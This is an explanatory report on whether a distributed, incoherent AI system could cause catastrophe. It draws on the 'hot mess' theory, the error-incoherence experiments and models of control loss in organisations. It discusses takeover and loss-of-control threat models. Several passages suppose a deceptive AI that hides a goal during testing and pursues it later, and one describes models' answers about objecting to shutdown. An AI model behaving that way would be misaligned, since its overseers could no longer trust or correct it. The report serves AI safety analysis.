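# Could an incoherent distributed AI still cause catastrophe?

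## What is an incoherent distributed AI?

A distributed AI system consists of many AI agents, or many copies of one agent, that interact and together have effects none of them has alone. An agent here is a program that takes actions as well as answering questions. It runs code, sends messages or spends money, then checks the result and picks its next step. A distributed system is incoherent, roughly, when its agents, taken together, do not pursue any one goal.

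The best-known arguments that AI could destroy or permanently overpower humanity concern a single, very capable agent with a slightly wrong goal, rather than an incoherent distributed AI. The stock example is a machine told to produce as many paperclips as possible, which overthrows governments because that leads to more paperclips. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine-learning researcher, objected in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* that this story depends on "supercoherence", meaning that the agent must pursue its goal far more single-mindedly than any person or institution does. He called people a hot mess and suspects that clever machines will be one too. If he is right, and if powerful AI also arrives as a crowd of agents, one premise of the paperclip story no longer holds. He concludes that people should worry less about this route to disaster.

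That may be correct. It is hard to check, though, while people use the word "coherent" for at least four different properties.

### Many agents, one system

Richard Ngo (2020) described a strong version of a distributed AI system in *AGIs as collectives*. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. Ngo's "collective AGI" is a large number of AGIs that work together in roughly the way people do. He expects something like it even if developers only ever train one AGI. He argues that they will have strong incentives to copy it many times to get more work done, and that if the work produces knowledge, they will gain by letting the copies communicate. He compares this to how humans took the world from chimpanzees, which took millions of humans with a shared and growing culture because no single human was intelligent enough to do it.

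Ngo distinguishes a collective AGI from a single AGI with many internal modules, which developers would train as a whole on one objective. He also distinguishes it from Comprehensive AI Services, a model of the future in which specialised AIs link up to complete tasks. The members of a collective AGI are much alike, may even start out identical, and can each fill many roles. Each might pursue its own large-scale goals, and they cooperate only because cooperation fits their individual incentives. "Distributed AI system" is a broader term that also covers linked specialist services and agents that have no arrangement to cooperate and merely act in the same market or on the same network.

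A hypothetical wholesale firm runs on five thousand AI agents. Some forecast demand, some buy stock, some set prices, some answer customers, and some write the software that the rest depend on. Most run on the same underlying model with different instructions. Each agent handles only a small part of the business and none could run it alone, but together they fill warehouses and move money, and they can bankrupt a supplier.

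A commenter on Ngo's essay suggested a test that could help decide whether this firm is one AI or many, which is to cut every cable connecting two sets of computers. If both sides still show goal-seeking behaviour, it makes sense to count more than one AI. By this test the wholesaler is more than one AI, since the pricing agents would go on setting prices without the buyers, though badly. But the same commenter doubted that the distinction between one AI and many is deep, and thought that a lot of real cases would be an ambiguous mixture.

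### Four things called coherence

Sohl-Dickstein asked volunteers to rank 60 entities by coherence, including animals, well-known people, institutions and machine-learning models. He phrased the question in three ways to try to make it clearer: how well one fixed utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) can explain what the entity does, how well its behaviour fits a self-consistent set of goals, and to what degree it is "not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". The volunteers' rankings differed wildly, while a separate group that ranked the same entities by intelligence mostly agreed. He suspected that people had interpreted the coherence question differently.

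His first two wordings come closest to meaning that the whole system has one goal. From here on, "coherence" without a qualifier means coherence in this sense, the degree to which a system's actions serve one consistent set of goals. For example, the wholesaler is coherent if its buying, pricing and advertising all serve profit, and incoherent if they serve no common goal.

His third wording is about friction between parts, which is a separate matter. The distinction comes from a forum discussion of RobertM's *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), a critique of later work by Sohl-Dickstein and others. One commenter proposed the name *relative coherence* for how well a system's parts work together compared with how well they could after some small rearrangement. When relative coherence is low, the parts are poorly coordinated and the system achieves less than it could.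 At the wholesaler, for example, one group of agents might sell off pallets at a discount while another group buys the same goods at full price.

A second commenter distinguished two ways that relative coherence can be low, and the difference matters for danger. In the first, the parts merely fail to help each other, like a theorem that a student has learned by rote and cannot connect to anything else. In the second, the parts undo each other's work, as when somebody makes the same resolution every January and drops it every February.

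The first commenter uses *absolute coherence* to mean the ability to put many things together, or more exactly, how much action a system can apply to one task, however wasteful it is otherwise. The commenter's example was Google, which is probably less coherent in the relative sense than when it had fewer than ten employees, but is obviously more capable. A giant company duplicates much more work than ten people in a room, but it can still put more engineers on a single project than the early company had staff.

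The remaining meaning is consistency over repeated attempts. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran models many times on the same task and measured *error incoherence*, the share of a model's error that comes from variation between attempts rather than from a consistent bias. This is a fairly narrow property of errors. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores zero. RobertM complained that by this standard a rock is extremely coherent, and that the paper's conclusions relied on the ordinary meaning of the word. A reply on behalf of the paper's team conceded part of this and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The revised paper's abstract uses "error-incoherence" throughout, where the earlier version used "incoherence".

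The AI company Anthropic described incoherence on its Alignment Science Blog as "unpredictable, self-undermining behavior that doesn't optimize for any consistent objective". This description treats variation between attempts, friction between parts and the lack of a common goal as one property, but a system can have any one of them without the other two.

### Some hard cases

The four properties come apart quickly on actual examples. The ratings below are rough judgements, and some are open to dispute.

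| | One goal for the whole | Relative coherence | Absolute coherence | Same answer on repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | High | High | Almost none | High |
| Start-up with ten staff | High | High | Low | Middling |
| Large company | Middling | Low | High | Middling |
| Legislature | Low | Low | High once a majority forms | Low |
| 10,000 identical copies with conflicting tasks | None | Very low | Low, until somebody changes the tasks | Depends on the model |

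The thermostat does best on three of the four measures and can only switch the heating on and off. The second commenter thought that Sohl-Dickstein's first two wordings explain why people would call a thermostat a more coherent agent than Google, since the thermostat has one simple, well-defined target. On this reading, intelligent entities look incoherent partly because they can pursue more goals, and more complicated ones. A large company with forty product lines is not disorganised just because it has more going on than a start-up with one.

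A legislature is harder to classify. Its members have goals, often strong ones, and spend much of their effort blocking each other. It can approve spending in one vote and refuse the borrowing to pay for it in another. The same vote might go differently a month later if a few members were absent or the amendments came in a different order. A majority of one can still commit the revenue and army of an entire state, so a legislature's absolute coherence is very high on a few days and low for most of the year, though most people would call it incoherent in every sense.

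Suppose that ten thousand copies of one model trade on a commodity market, and that half have the task of pushing the price up and half of pushing it down. The swarm has no common goal, and nearly all of its effort cancels out. Yet any two copies will tend to give similar answers to a factual question, because they are the same model. They are also perfectly suited to working together, so their relative coherence is poor, because the gap between how they do cooperate and how they could is about as wide as it can get. One new line of instructions could close that gap, whereas a legislature would need years of persuasion. A low relative coherence score today is therefore weak evidence of how coherent the system will be next week, at least for systems whose parts are copies.

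### A purposeful part of a purposeless whole

Each copy in that swarm has a clear aim, but the swarm as a whole has none. Coherence therefore depends on the level at which we assess it, and knowing whether the agents are coherent does not tell us whether the group is.

Jan Kulveit (2024), in *Hierarchical Agency*, an edited conversation with Anthropic's model Claude, calls a larger agent made up of smaller ones a "superagent" and the smaller ones "subagents". He tells a superagent from a mere gathering with a test borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which is whether ascribing beliefs and desires to the group helps predict its behavior. This often helps with a corporation, but not with the crowd in a shopping mall, which is easier to predict by considering individual shoppers and the width of the corridors. Kulveit admits that he has no satisfactory account of what makes the difference.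 He wants a theory that treats a whole and its parts as the same type of mathematical object at every scale. Ngo has since begun looking for such a "scale-free" theory too, but neither has finished one.

A comment on Kulveit's post gives a small example showing that the gap between levels exists even in the simplest setting. Two agents each choose heads, tails or the flip of a fair coin. The commenter ascribes intent to a choice if some combination of beliefs and preferences would make it the single best choice. Suppose that both agents flip. Each agent's choice makes sense on its own, because the agent could be playing matching pennies against an opponent that it believes will anticipate whichever side it picks. In that game, one player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ, so flipping is the best choice against such an opponent.

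Now treat the pair as one agent that chose "flip, flip". Each of the four outcomes has probability ¼, so whatever value *u* the pair might place on the outcomes, its expected value is

¼ [*u*(HH) + *u*(HT) + *u*(TH) + *u*(TT)].

The value of "flip, flip" is an average of the values of the four definite choices, such as "heads, heads", so at least one of those choices must do at least as well. No preference makes "flip, flip" the single best option, which means the pair has no intent even though both agents do. The pair would have had intent if each agent had picked a side. The commenter calls the model extremely simplistic, and it leaves out nearly everything about real organisations, but it does show that a group can lack intent when all its members have it.

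The same thing could look quite ordinary at the wholesaler. Pricing agents cut prices to clear old stock, and buying agents treat the jump in sales as new demand and order more. The warehouse fills up although no agent aims to fill it, and nobody would predict this from the firm's goals.

### How bad is a catastrophe?

In this report, "catastrophe" means harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control over society. Extinction is worse, and we use a separate term for it.

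Writers on this subject often use looser terms. Sohl-Dickstein contrasts the existential risk from an AI that narrowly pursues the wrong goal with the risks from an AI that pursues no consistent goal, which he finds "more in line with industrial accidents or misinformation". Hägele and colleagues also speak of industrial accidents. That phrase describes harm caused by an unintended malfunction, but doesn't specify how large the harm is. An example from Anthropic's summary, which RobertM quotes, is an AI that is supposed to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted by French poetry, and lets the plant melt down. A fault in factory control software is an industrial accident whether it affects one factory or ten thousand on the same afternoon.

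The outcomes also require a system to have different properties. Mass death can happen within a week, so it requires reach but little persistence. Loss of control has to last. An agent could make it last by actively resisting people, and a web of services that people depend on too much to switch off might do the same. People might live comfortably despite having lost control. In the discussion under Ngo's essay, one participant was less worried about the end of the world than about a future in which humanity survives but its values govern only a small fraction of the universe.

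Extinction is the hardest catastrophe to imagine without intent, because the harm has to reach the last scattered survivors. Yet Sohl-Dickstein describes such a scenario in a list of AI-related existential risks that seem to him at least as plausible as a misaligned superintelligence. AIs outcompete people at every paid job, people live on their savings for a while, and eventually everyone dies from lack of food and shelter. No AI in this scenario has the goal of killing anyone. He presents it as a separate danger, not as a result of incoherence, so it does not contradict his argument, but it does count against any broader claim that extinction requires an AI that intends it.

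### The inference

Ngo stated the general idea behind the reassuring view in the same discussion. The main arguments that AGI will be unsafe, he said, depend on it having certain properties, such as goal-directed agency, so an AGI that has less of them should be safer, all else equal. The other participant rejected this outright, arguing that most kinds of AGI are probably unsafe whether or not they are strongly agentic. Ngo thought a collective would likely be less goal-directed than a single AGI of equal intelligence, since its members may work towards different goals, but that competition among them could still push the group towards dangerous behaviour.

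Hägele and colleagues make the more limited claim that future AIs will sometimes cause accidents but are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. They tested individual models, so applying the result to thousands of interacting agents requires a further inference.

The full argument is that an AI would need to sustain effort towards some harmful end to cause a catastrophe, and agents that share no goal cannot do this because they waste their effort or work against each other. This would make the less coherent of two distributed AI systems with equally capable parts less dangerous.

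## Why might less coherence mean less danger?

The reassuring argument has five steps:

1. Taking control of a society, or killing most of the people in it, would require months or years of coordinated action while people try to stop it.
2. An incoherent system cannot keep this up.
3. An incoherent system also shows its faults early, while it is still too weak to do much damage, so people can repair it or stop relying on it.
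4. Highly capable AI will be incoherent.
5. Its failures will therefore resemble industrial accidents, which can kill people but do not build on each other.

Long plans are fragile even when nobody resists them. If a plan has 200 steps that must all work, and the system gets each one right 99% of the time, its chance of completing the plan is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. With 500 steps, the chance is below 1%. A coherent agent can do better because it notices when a step has failed and tries another way to reach its goal. A system without a stable goal has nothing to check its steps against, so its errors accumulate.

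AI agents do sometimes fail like this. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes Vending-Bench, a test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business. A run can exceed 20 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a "meltdown" loop and rarely recovered. The breakdowns had no clear connection to how full the model's context window (the text it can consider at once) was, so a larger window might not prevent them.

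*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) uses a benchmark on which 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times. The same model can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so ability alone doesn't determine the outcome. The paper proposes that successful runs tend to use much the same set of tools, while failing runs stray from it. An agent that strays while writing a sales report would presumably also stray during a long harmful task, such as carrying out a coup. But the paper also suggests putting tighter limits on random behaviour while the agent works, and if that succeeds, it could make agents better at long tasks of every kind.

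Sohl-Dickstein thinks that an AI's incoherence "will be obvious at every stage of development". By contrast, an AI that very consistently pursues a slightly wrong goal may seem cooperative until that goal conflicts with human interests. People who deploy an incoherent AI will have already seen it behave incoherently, but this helps only if the faults of a large system resemble those of a small one.

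### Control loss in large organisations

An older version of the argument applies to distributed AI systems and does not depend on how consistent each agent is. In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), the economist Oliver Williamson wanted to explain why firms do not grow for ever. He drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which people passed stories and pictures along a chain, each reproducing the previous person's version. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few steps, and opinions turned into their opposites. In one chain, eighteen people redrew a picture of an owl in turn, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat.

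Williamson thought that hierarchies rely on the same kind of copying. Reports go up through the layers and instructions come down, and every layer loses part of both. He defined control as the fraction *a* of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. If *a* is the same at every step, the fraction that survives from the top of an organisation with *n* levels to the bottom is

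*A* = *a*ⁿ⁻¹.

Suppose the owner of the wholesale firm wants it to treat small suppliers gently, and this wish passes through six handovers from a planning agent to the agents that place orders. If each handover preserves 90% of the wish, 53% (0.9⁶) reaches the agents that place orders. If each preserves 80%, only 26% does.

Williamson held that control loss would occur even if subordinates shared their superiors' objectives perfectly, and that it would be worse if they did not. Control would be lost in the same way whether the goal at the top was harmful or good, so on this model even a large AI system with a single harmful purpose would carry it out badly.

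An organisation that loses some control at each level could still do a great deal. If each superior manages *s* subordinates and keeps a fraction *a* of control over them, output in the model grows in proportion to (*as*)ⁿ⁻¹, where *n* is the number of levels. With ten subordinates each and 90% control, an extra level multiplies output by nine rather than ten. An organisation with seven levels then has a million workers at the bottom, who achieve as much of what the top wants as 531,441 perfectly controlled workers would. Williamson's firm stops growing because each extra level also multiplies the wage bill by ten, so growth eventually becomes unprofitable even though output is still rising.

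The organisation researchers van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) argued in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* that control also decays over time. In their simulation, one boss bases her orders and questions on what she already knows, one honest worker answers as well as he can, and every message loses a little information on the way. In eight of ten runs, each of 100 decision periods, control collapsed suddenly and permanently at an unpredictable moment. The other two runs collapsed when the researchers extended them.

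This result depends heavily on the assumption that the quality of the worker's answers falls faster than the quality of the boss's questions. When the two fell in proportion, control varied but never collapsed. It collapsed only after the researchers raised the relationship to the power of 1.2, which they did because people in Bartlett-style experiments garble material more when it makes less sense to them. The researchers say that the model "does not prove anything".

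Economists have also disputed the original model. Marris and Mueller argued in 1980 that monitoring could stop errors from compounding, so that organisations could grow indefinitely without losing efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this, arguing that a copy cannot be more faithful than its original. Their objection holds when each person hears a message only from the person before them, but in most offices a worker can also read the original memo. If the wholesaler's agents all read the owner's own words, they could still misunderstand them, but retelling would add no errors. Organisations can also change *a*. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* uses a version of Williamson's model to compare ways of raising control, such as mentoring and closer links between managers and their subordinates, in organisations with three to eleven levels.

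### The 2023 survey

Control loss makes a large system clumsy however capable its members are. Under Sohl-Dickstein's hot mess theory, the members themselves also become less coherent as they become more capable. He reasoned that pursuing only one well-defined goal is an extremely strong constraint, and that it should be harder for more intelligent systems to satisfy because they are more complex. He had also noticed that when language models misbehave, they almost never have a clear alternative goal. They do something ill-conceived that depends on small details of the prompt or on the random seed.

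Sohl-Dickstein tried to test this with a survey of 14 people he knew, all of whom had a PhD or were working towards one and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four drew up the list of 60 entities, five sorted it by intelligence and six sorted it by coherence. (One person both helped to draw it up and sorted it by intelligence.) He did not tell the participants his hypothesis, and he shuffled the list for each person sorting it.

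Entities that one group of raters judged more intelligent tended to seem less coherent to the other group. This held separately for living creatures, human organisations and machine-learning models. At the same estimated intelligence, raters judged machine-learning models far less coherent than living creatures.

Sohl-Dickstein points out that the negative relation between intelligence and coherence was larger than the error bars, so disagreement among the coherence raters did not obscure it. But he also suggests that people may rate clever things as incoherent because they cannot follow what those things are doing, which would make the result nearly worthless as reassurance. Crows might be just as coherent as sea anemones, but we might understand less of what crows do. If so, a superintelligent AI would look the most incoherent of all, because we would understand it least.

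He called the survey a pilot with suggestive, not definitive, results. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes his arguments as reasonable and made in good faith but not strong enough to significantly support his conclusions. That seems right, since the survey had only eleven raters.

However, he also speculated that the internal rules of corporations might let them direct many people towards a more coherent goal than any of those people could manage alone. If so, he added, AI developers might do better to build frameworks in which many models work together than to make each model more powerful. The incoherence of individual agents would then be a poor guide to how the whole system behaves.

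### The "Hot Mess" experiments

Sohl-Dickstein wanted objective measurements to replace the opinions of his friends, and the 2026 paper by Hägele and colleagues, of whom he is one, supplies one:

error incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

The denominator is the model's total error. Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Suppose two agents each attempt the same coding task 30 times, and ten automatic tests check each attempt. Agent A always fails the same test and passes the other nine. Agent B fails each of the ten tests on three attempts. Both fail 30 tests out of 300, so both have an error of 0.10. Squaring the share of attempts that fail each test, then averaging over the ten tests, gives bias². The rest of the error is variance.

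| | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0% |
| Agent B | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

Agent A might be leaving a hole in the code on purpose, or it might not know how to write that part. Agent B can write every part but is unreliable. We can use the measure to distinguish A from B, but not to determine why A leaves the hole.

The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, which were among the leading models in summer 2025, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The tasks included general-knowledge and graduate-level science questions, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as whether the model would object to being shut down. Each model answered each question at least 30 times.

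Their most robust result is that error incoherence rose in every setting as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. On the software repairs, o3-mini started with the lowest error incoherence and rose most steeply, while o4-mini started higher and rose less. In one example, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at a question about its own disconnection. The team chose that example because its variance was among the highest in the data, and it concerns what a model says about itself rather than anything it did. Still, an AI that changes its answer this often about being switched off does not sound like one with a settled plan to prevent it.

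The results for model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. As the models grew, their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the team calls the trend on the hardest questions noisy. The Gemma3 family showed a similar pattern, but in the Llama3 family error incoherence did not rise with size on the hardest general-knowledge questions. Across Qwen3, reasoning length predicted error incoherence better than model size did.

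The clearest effect of model size came from an artificial task. The team trained small models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function by taking many small steps downhill. Larger models ended up closer to the lowest point, but bias fell much faster with size than variance did. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. If large AI systems develop in the same order, their remaining failures will mostly be inconsistent mistakes rather than consistent pursuit of the wrong goal.

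Another of their experiments matters more for distributed systems and is less comforting. The team averaged the answers of several attempts by o4-mini and found, as theory predicts, that variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts while bias did not change. If a model has a bias² of 0.2 and a variance of 0.2, its error incoherence is 50%. Averaging ten attempts cuts the variance to 0.02 and the error incoherence to 9%. The team notes that this is impractical for an agent that acts in the world, because it usually cannot undo an action and try again. But ten copies could vote before any of them acts, and a collective that did so would be much more consistent than its members, including in its mistakes.

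### Disputes over the measure

Incoherence might rise with the length of reasoning only because harder questions take longer to think about. One commenter in the discussion of *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* thought the result was trivially obvious. The commenter argued that harder tasks cause more mistakes, but there is no reason to expect them to cause more consistent pursuit of a wrong goal, so the share of mistakes that are inconsistent has to go up.

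Hägele and colleagues tried to remove the effect of difficulty by comparing, for each question, the attempts on which a model reasoned for longer than its median with those on which it reasoned for less. Both groups were about equally accurate, but error incoherence was substantially higher in the longer one. Holding the question fixed is much better than comparing easy questions with hard ones, but the questions themselves could still explain the scatter. On many questions, a short argument can plausibly support only one or two of the options, while a long argument can support almost any of them. Any reasoner who thought about such questions for a long time would then show the same scatter.

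Which explanation is right may not matter much for present models, since a takeover would be a long task either way. It matters more for predicting how future models will behave. If long problems simply have more places to go wrong, a sufficiently capable model might avoid most of the mistakes.

RobertM objected to both the measure and its name. He gave the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which hardly ever makes a mistake but has an error incoherence of at least 99.9%. On the coding measure, an agent that passes a single test with probability *p* has an error of 1 − *p* and a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). Its error incoherence on that test is therefore *p*, so a better agent always scores as more "incoherent". Another commenter pointed out that a perfect player of a game like matching pennies, who has to randomise, would also count as heavily incoherent.

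RobertM thought the abstract emphasised the wrong results on model size. He read most of the experiments as showing that error incoherence stayed level or fell as models grew. In the Gemma3 family, it fell on four of the five groups of general-knowledge questions and rose slightly on the hardest group. He attributed some of the other rises to noise. He also denied that the bowl experiment was relevant to misalignment, because the small models were aiming for the bottom and lacked the skill to reach it. He accepted that the paper could honestly have reported that errors become less consistent as tasks get longer.

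Hidden goals are a more serious problem for the argument that less coherence means less danger. A model that behaved well during testing while waiting for an opportunity to pursue a hidden goal would make few errors that revealed the goal, and the errors it did make could look random. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge in their revised blog post that their method requires a well-defined right answer, which limits what they can measure about hidden objectives.

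Someone in the same discussion did defend the experiments. In the standard story of misalignment, an AI acquires a powerful general ability to achieve goals before it has the right goal. Such an AI should fail consistently, because it would competently pursue the wrong goal. An AI that picked a new goal every day would drop the previous day's work and get little done. Inconsistent errors are therefore some evidence against the standard story, though the defender considered them extremely weak evidence about much more capable AI. RobertM was not persuaded. He expected both bias and variance to fall as models improve, and thought a deceptive AI was possible whichever fell faster.

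The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. A language model is a dynamical system, meaning that each state leads to the next by some rule, and almost none of the possible dynamical systems optimise a fixed goal (mathematically, those that do have measure zero). RobertM responded with an objection generated by the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, which was that the systems that produce grammatical English also have measure zero. Developers train systems to do particular things rather than choosing them at random.

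Besides conceding the point about the measure's name, the team agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment, especially for superintelligence. It also acknowledged that the experiments had not studied two other kinds of coherence, which are how few errors a model makes and whether the errors within a single transcript are related. In the revised blog post, the team changed "evidence" about future failures to "a piece of evidence", replaced a heading about "supercoherence" with one about errors, and removed the sentence "Incoherent AI isn't safe AI." The paper's abstract kept its prediction about industrial accidents.

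A further critique, *The Hot Mess Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes*, accepts the finding about length but argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and fixes. If some of those fixes are easy, today's figures will be a poor guide to later models.

### Will capable AI be incoherent?

The experiments give fairly good evidence that when the leading models of 2025 failed at long tasks, they tended to fail in a different way each time. This is probably relevant to their successors. But the claim that AI becomes less coherent as it becomes more capable has much weaker support. Larger models were more coherent in some measurements and less coherent in others, and the survey is the only evidence about coherence in the sense of having one consistent set of goals.

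Developers also have strong reasons to make the claim false. A commenter on RobertM's post asked how anyone could expect less coherence from an industry that competes on a benchmark from the research organisation METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete. Models released since the experiments can complete much longer tasks. Another commenter argued that a data centre full of brilliant AIs would have to work together well on long projects to produce anything useful, so a company that built an incoherent one would presumably keep working on it until it improved.

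Even if Hägele and colleagues are right about everything they measured, their findings are reassuring only about goals that nobody trained for. They worry that when developers train a model on a badly chosen objective, variance and accidental bias will both shrink as the model improves, leaving error that comes mostly from the objective itself. The result would be a capable AI that consistently pursues the wrong goal because its developers trained it to.

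Sohl-Dickstein wrote in 2023 that people should worry about the more frightening kind of misalignment if intelligence and coherence began to increase together. Models are completing longer and longer tasks, which is close enough to coherence to make his premise that capable AI will be incoherent look less secure than it did then. It is not quite what he meant by coherence, since an agent can finish a week's work without having any lasting goal of its own.

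## Does disorder cancel out greater power?

Suppose that capable AI does turn out to be incoherent. This makes it less dangerous only if its coherence falls faster than its power grows. Sohl-Dickstein raised the problem himself in his 2023 essay, among the reasons why his conclusion might mislead. The capability that an entity brings to an objective, he wrote, is roughly

effective capability = total capability × fraction of it applied coherently.

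A system with 100 units of capability that applies 80% of them coherently has an effective capability of 80. A later system with 1,000 units that applies only 30% of them coherently has an effective capability of 300, nearly four times as much, even though it wastes most of its units.

The later system would be less effective than its predecessor only if its coherence fell by a larger factor than its capability rose. Capability rose tenfold here, so the coherent fraction would have to drop from 80% to below 8%. More generally, suppose that each 1% gain in capability lowers a system's coherent fraction by about *k*% of its current value. Effective capability then rises if *k* is below 1, stays level if *k* is 1, and falls if *k* is above 1. In the example, *k* is about 0.43.

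Nobody knows what *k* is for AI. The volunteers in the 2023 survey only ranked entities, and their rankings can suggest that coherence falls with intelligence but not how fast. Sohl-Dickstein thought that experiments could settle this by measuring effective capability directly. For organisations, he also suggested estimating how much of a scarce resource, such as staff, money or time, is spent on activities with no direct link to the mission. At the wholesale firm, that might be the share of computing time that agents spend on orders other agents then cancel.

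The formula also leaves out what the rest of the capability does. The smaller system has 20 units that do not serve its goal, and the larger one has 700. Those 700 units are wasted if they cancel each other out, but if they go into side projects, the larger system has 35 times as much activity that its main goal does not govern, and some of it could be harmful.

### Competence and side effects

A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where people often debate AI risk, proposed multiplying intelligence by coherence and calling the result the "general competence factor". The commenter suggested replacing "intelligence" with this phrase in the classic arguments about AI risk, and thought the arguments would still hold. When developers train AI to do useful work, they select for this factor. An AI too incoherent to take over the world would also struggle to compete with more coherent AIs for customers.

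In the same discussion, Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, asked how anyone could know that existing estimates of an AI's power do not already account for its incoherence. If a model completes 60% of the tasks on a benchmark, that score already includes any failures caused by incoherence, so lowering it for incoherence would count the same weakness twice.

The substitution loses some information, though. A system with 1,000 units of capability and a coherent fraction of 0.1 has the same competence factor as a system with 125 units and a fraction of 0.8. The smaller system might follow one plan for months, while the larger one might do a hundred short jobs very well but abandon every long one. The classic arguments mostly concern an AI that keeps to its plans, so they do not automatically apply to one whose competence factor comes from short jobs.

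Gwern's main objection was that a powerful system can do harm without any such plan. He took Sohl-Dickstein to assume that a more powerful agent can harm a weaker one only if it is also more coherent. To rebut this, he rewrote the essay from the point of view of amoebas worrying about the arrival of humans. The amoebas have heard a story in which a food factory's owner orders a human to maximise production, and the human kills them all with bleach and soap and covers the Earth in crops. An amoeba researcher finds that humans are much less coherent than microbes and concludes that the story is unlikely to come true.

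People kill amoebas all the time, usually without noticing, by washing or by pouring bleach down the drain. Gwern added that he had accidentally broken coherent thermostats, and that the US Congress, which ranked near the bottom of the survey for coherence, still passes laws that bind him. RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, called Gwern's comment a sufficient refutation of the 2023 essay. He thought the survey showed, if anything, that coherence in the raters' sense has nothing to do with the ability to harm others.

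The parody refutes the assumption as Gwern worded it, but Sohl-Dickstein never claimed that incoherent AI would be harmless. He expected it to cause accidents, and he later said that losing control of a collection of hot messes seemed worryingly plausible. Gwern also offered a weaker assumption that is harder to refute: incoherence makes a powerful agent less dangerous than its power alone would imply. He then asked how much less dangerous, and how anybody would measure it. Answering that requires an estimate of something like *k*.

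Amoebas have also survived, and Gwern himself noted that they live wherever people do and in many places where people do not. The example shows that a powerful, disorganised species can kill enormous numbers of a weaker one as a side effect, but not that it will wipe the weaker one out. In another forum discussion, a participant accepted that a "hot mess" superintelligence could threaten humanity's existence, but thought this likely only if people were a real threat to it. People do not hunt down every ant, because it would be a poor use of energy.

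Another commenter observed that people constantly sabotage themselves, yet they still control whether gorillas survive. People didn't have to plan this; they wanted timber, farmland and minerals, and gorillas are few and breed slowly. A lasting loss of control to AI would put us in a position close to theirs.

But people could do this to gorillas only because some human projects are well organised. Another commenter argued that humans are extremely good at changing their environment, hot mess or not, since helicopters and roads would be unlikely to appear by accident. A country with no overall purpose can still have a highways department that finishes its roads. Side effects on this scale require parts that can each complete something large, so the argument applies much better to a swarm of competent agents with different goals than to a swarm of agents that cannot finish anything.

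### Do errors average out?

A distributed system might still be safe if its members' mistakes cancel. Suppose the wholesaler's agents place 10,000 orders in a week, with independent errors that average zero and have a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of one pallet. The average error per order then has a standard deviation of 1/√10,000, or 0.01 pallets, but the total error has a standard deviation of √10,000, or 100 pallets.

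The manager who looks at the average sees almost perfect ordering, but the warehouse still has to deal with the 100 pallets. Gwern made the same point about insurance. As an insurer adds contracts, its losses become more predictable as a percentage but can vary by more dollars, so adding contracts cannot rule out a loss above some fixed amount. Averaging therefore protects people more from harms that depend on the average, such as errors in a price that reflects many traders' estimates, than from harms that add up, such as debts or pollution.

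Even this much cancelling depends on independence. If *n* errors each have a standard deviation of 1, and every pair has a correlation of *ρ*, the standard deviation of their total is

√(*n*[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]).

For 10,000 orders, it works out as follows.

| Correlation between any two errors | Spread of the average | Spread of the total | Independent orders that would average out equally well |
|---|---|---|---|
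| 0 | 0.01 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | about 3,160 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 0.87 | about 8,660 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 1 |

A correlation of 0.1 would be hard to notice in any two orders, but it makes the total about 32 times as variable. Adding agents also soon stops helping, because however many orders the firm places, their average error will vary at least as much as the average error of ten independent orders.

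When Hägele and colleagues averaged repeated attempts, variance shrank and bias remained. Adding up many separate orders also leaves bias as most of the error, without any voting among agents. Suppose each order is too large by 0.1 pallets on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3, which gives an error incoherence of 90%. Over 10,000 independent orders, the firm buys an average of 1,000 pallets too many, with a standard deviation of 30, and the error incoherence of the total is about 0.1%. This result requires the bias to point the same way in every order. If agents over-order soap and under-order rice, some of the bias cancels too.

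Agents that share a model probably share some of its biases, but using models from different companies might not make their errors much less alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were known. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Some of the models may have seen answers to some questions in training, which would distort the figures.

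A more basic problem with comparing these correlations to the 0.1 in the example is that the study measured each error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who both give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads will always be wrong by the same amount in the same direction, however differently they reason. The correlations therefore mix shared mistakes with shared bad luck. For some harms the distinction does not matter, since trading agents surprised by the same event will lose money together either way. But replacing one model with another would not remove the part of the correlation that comes from luck.

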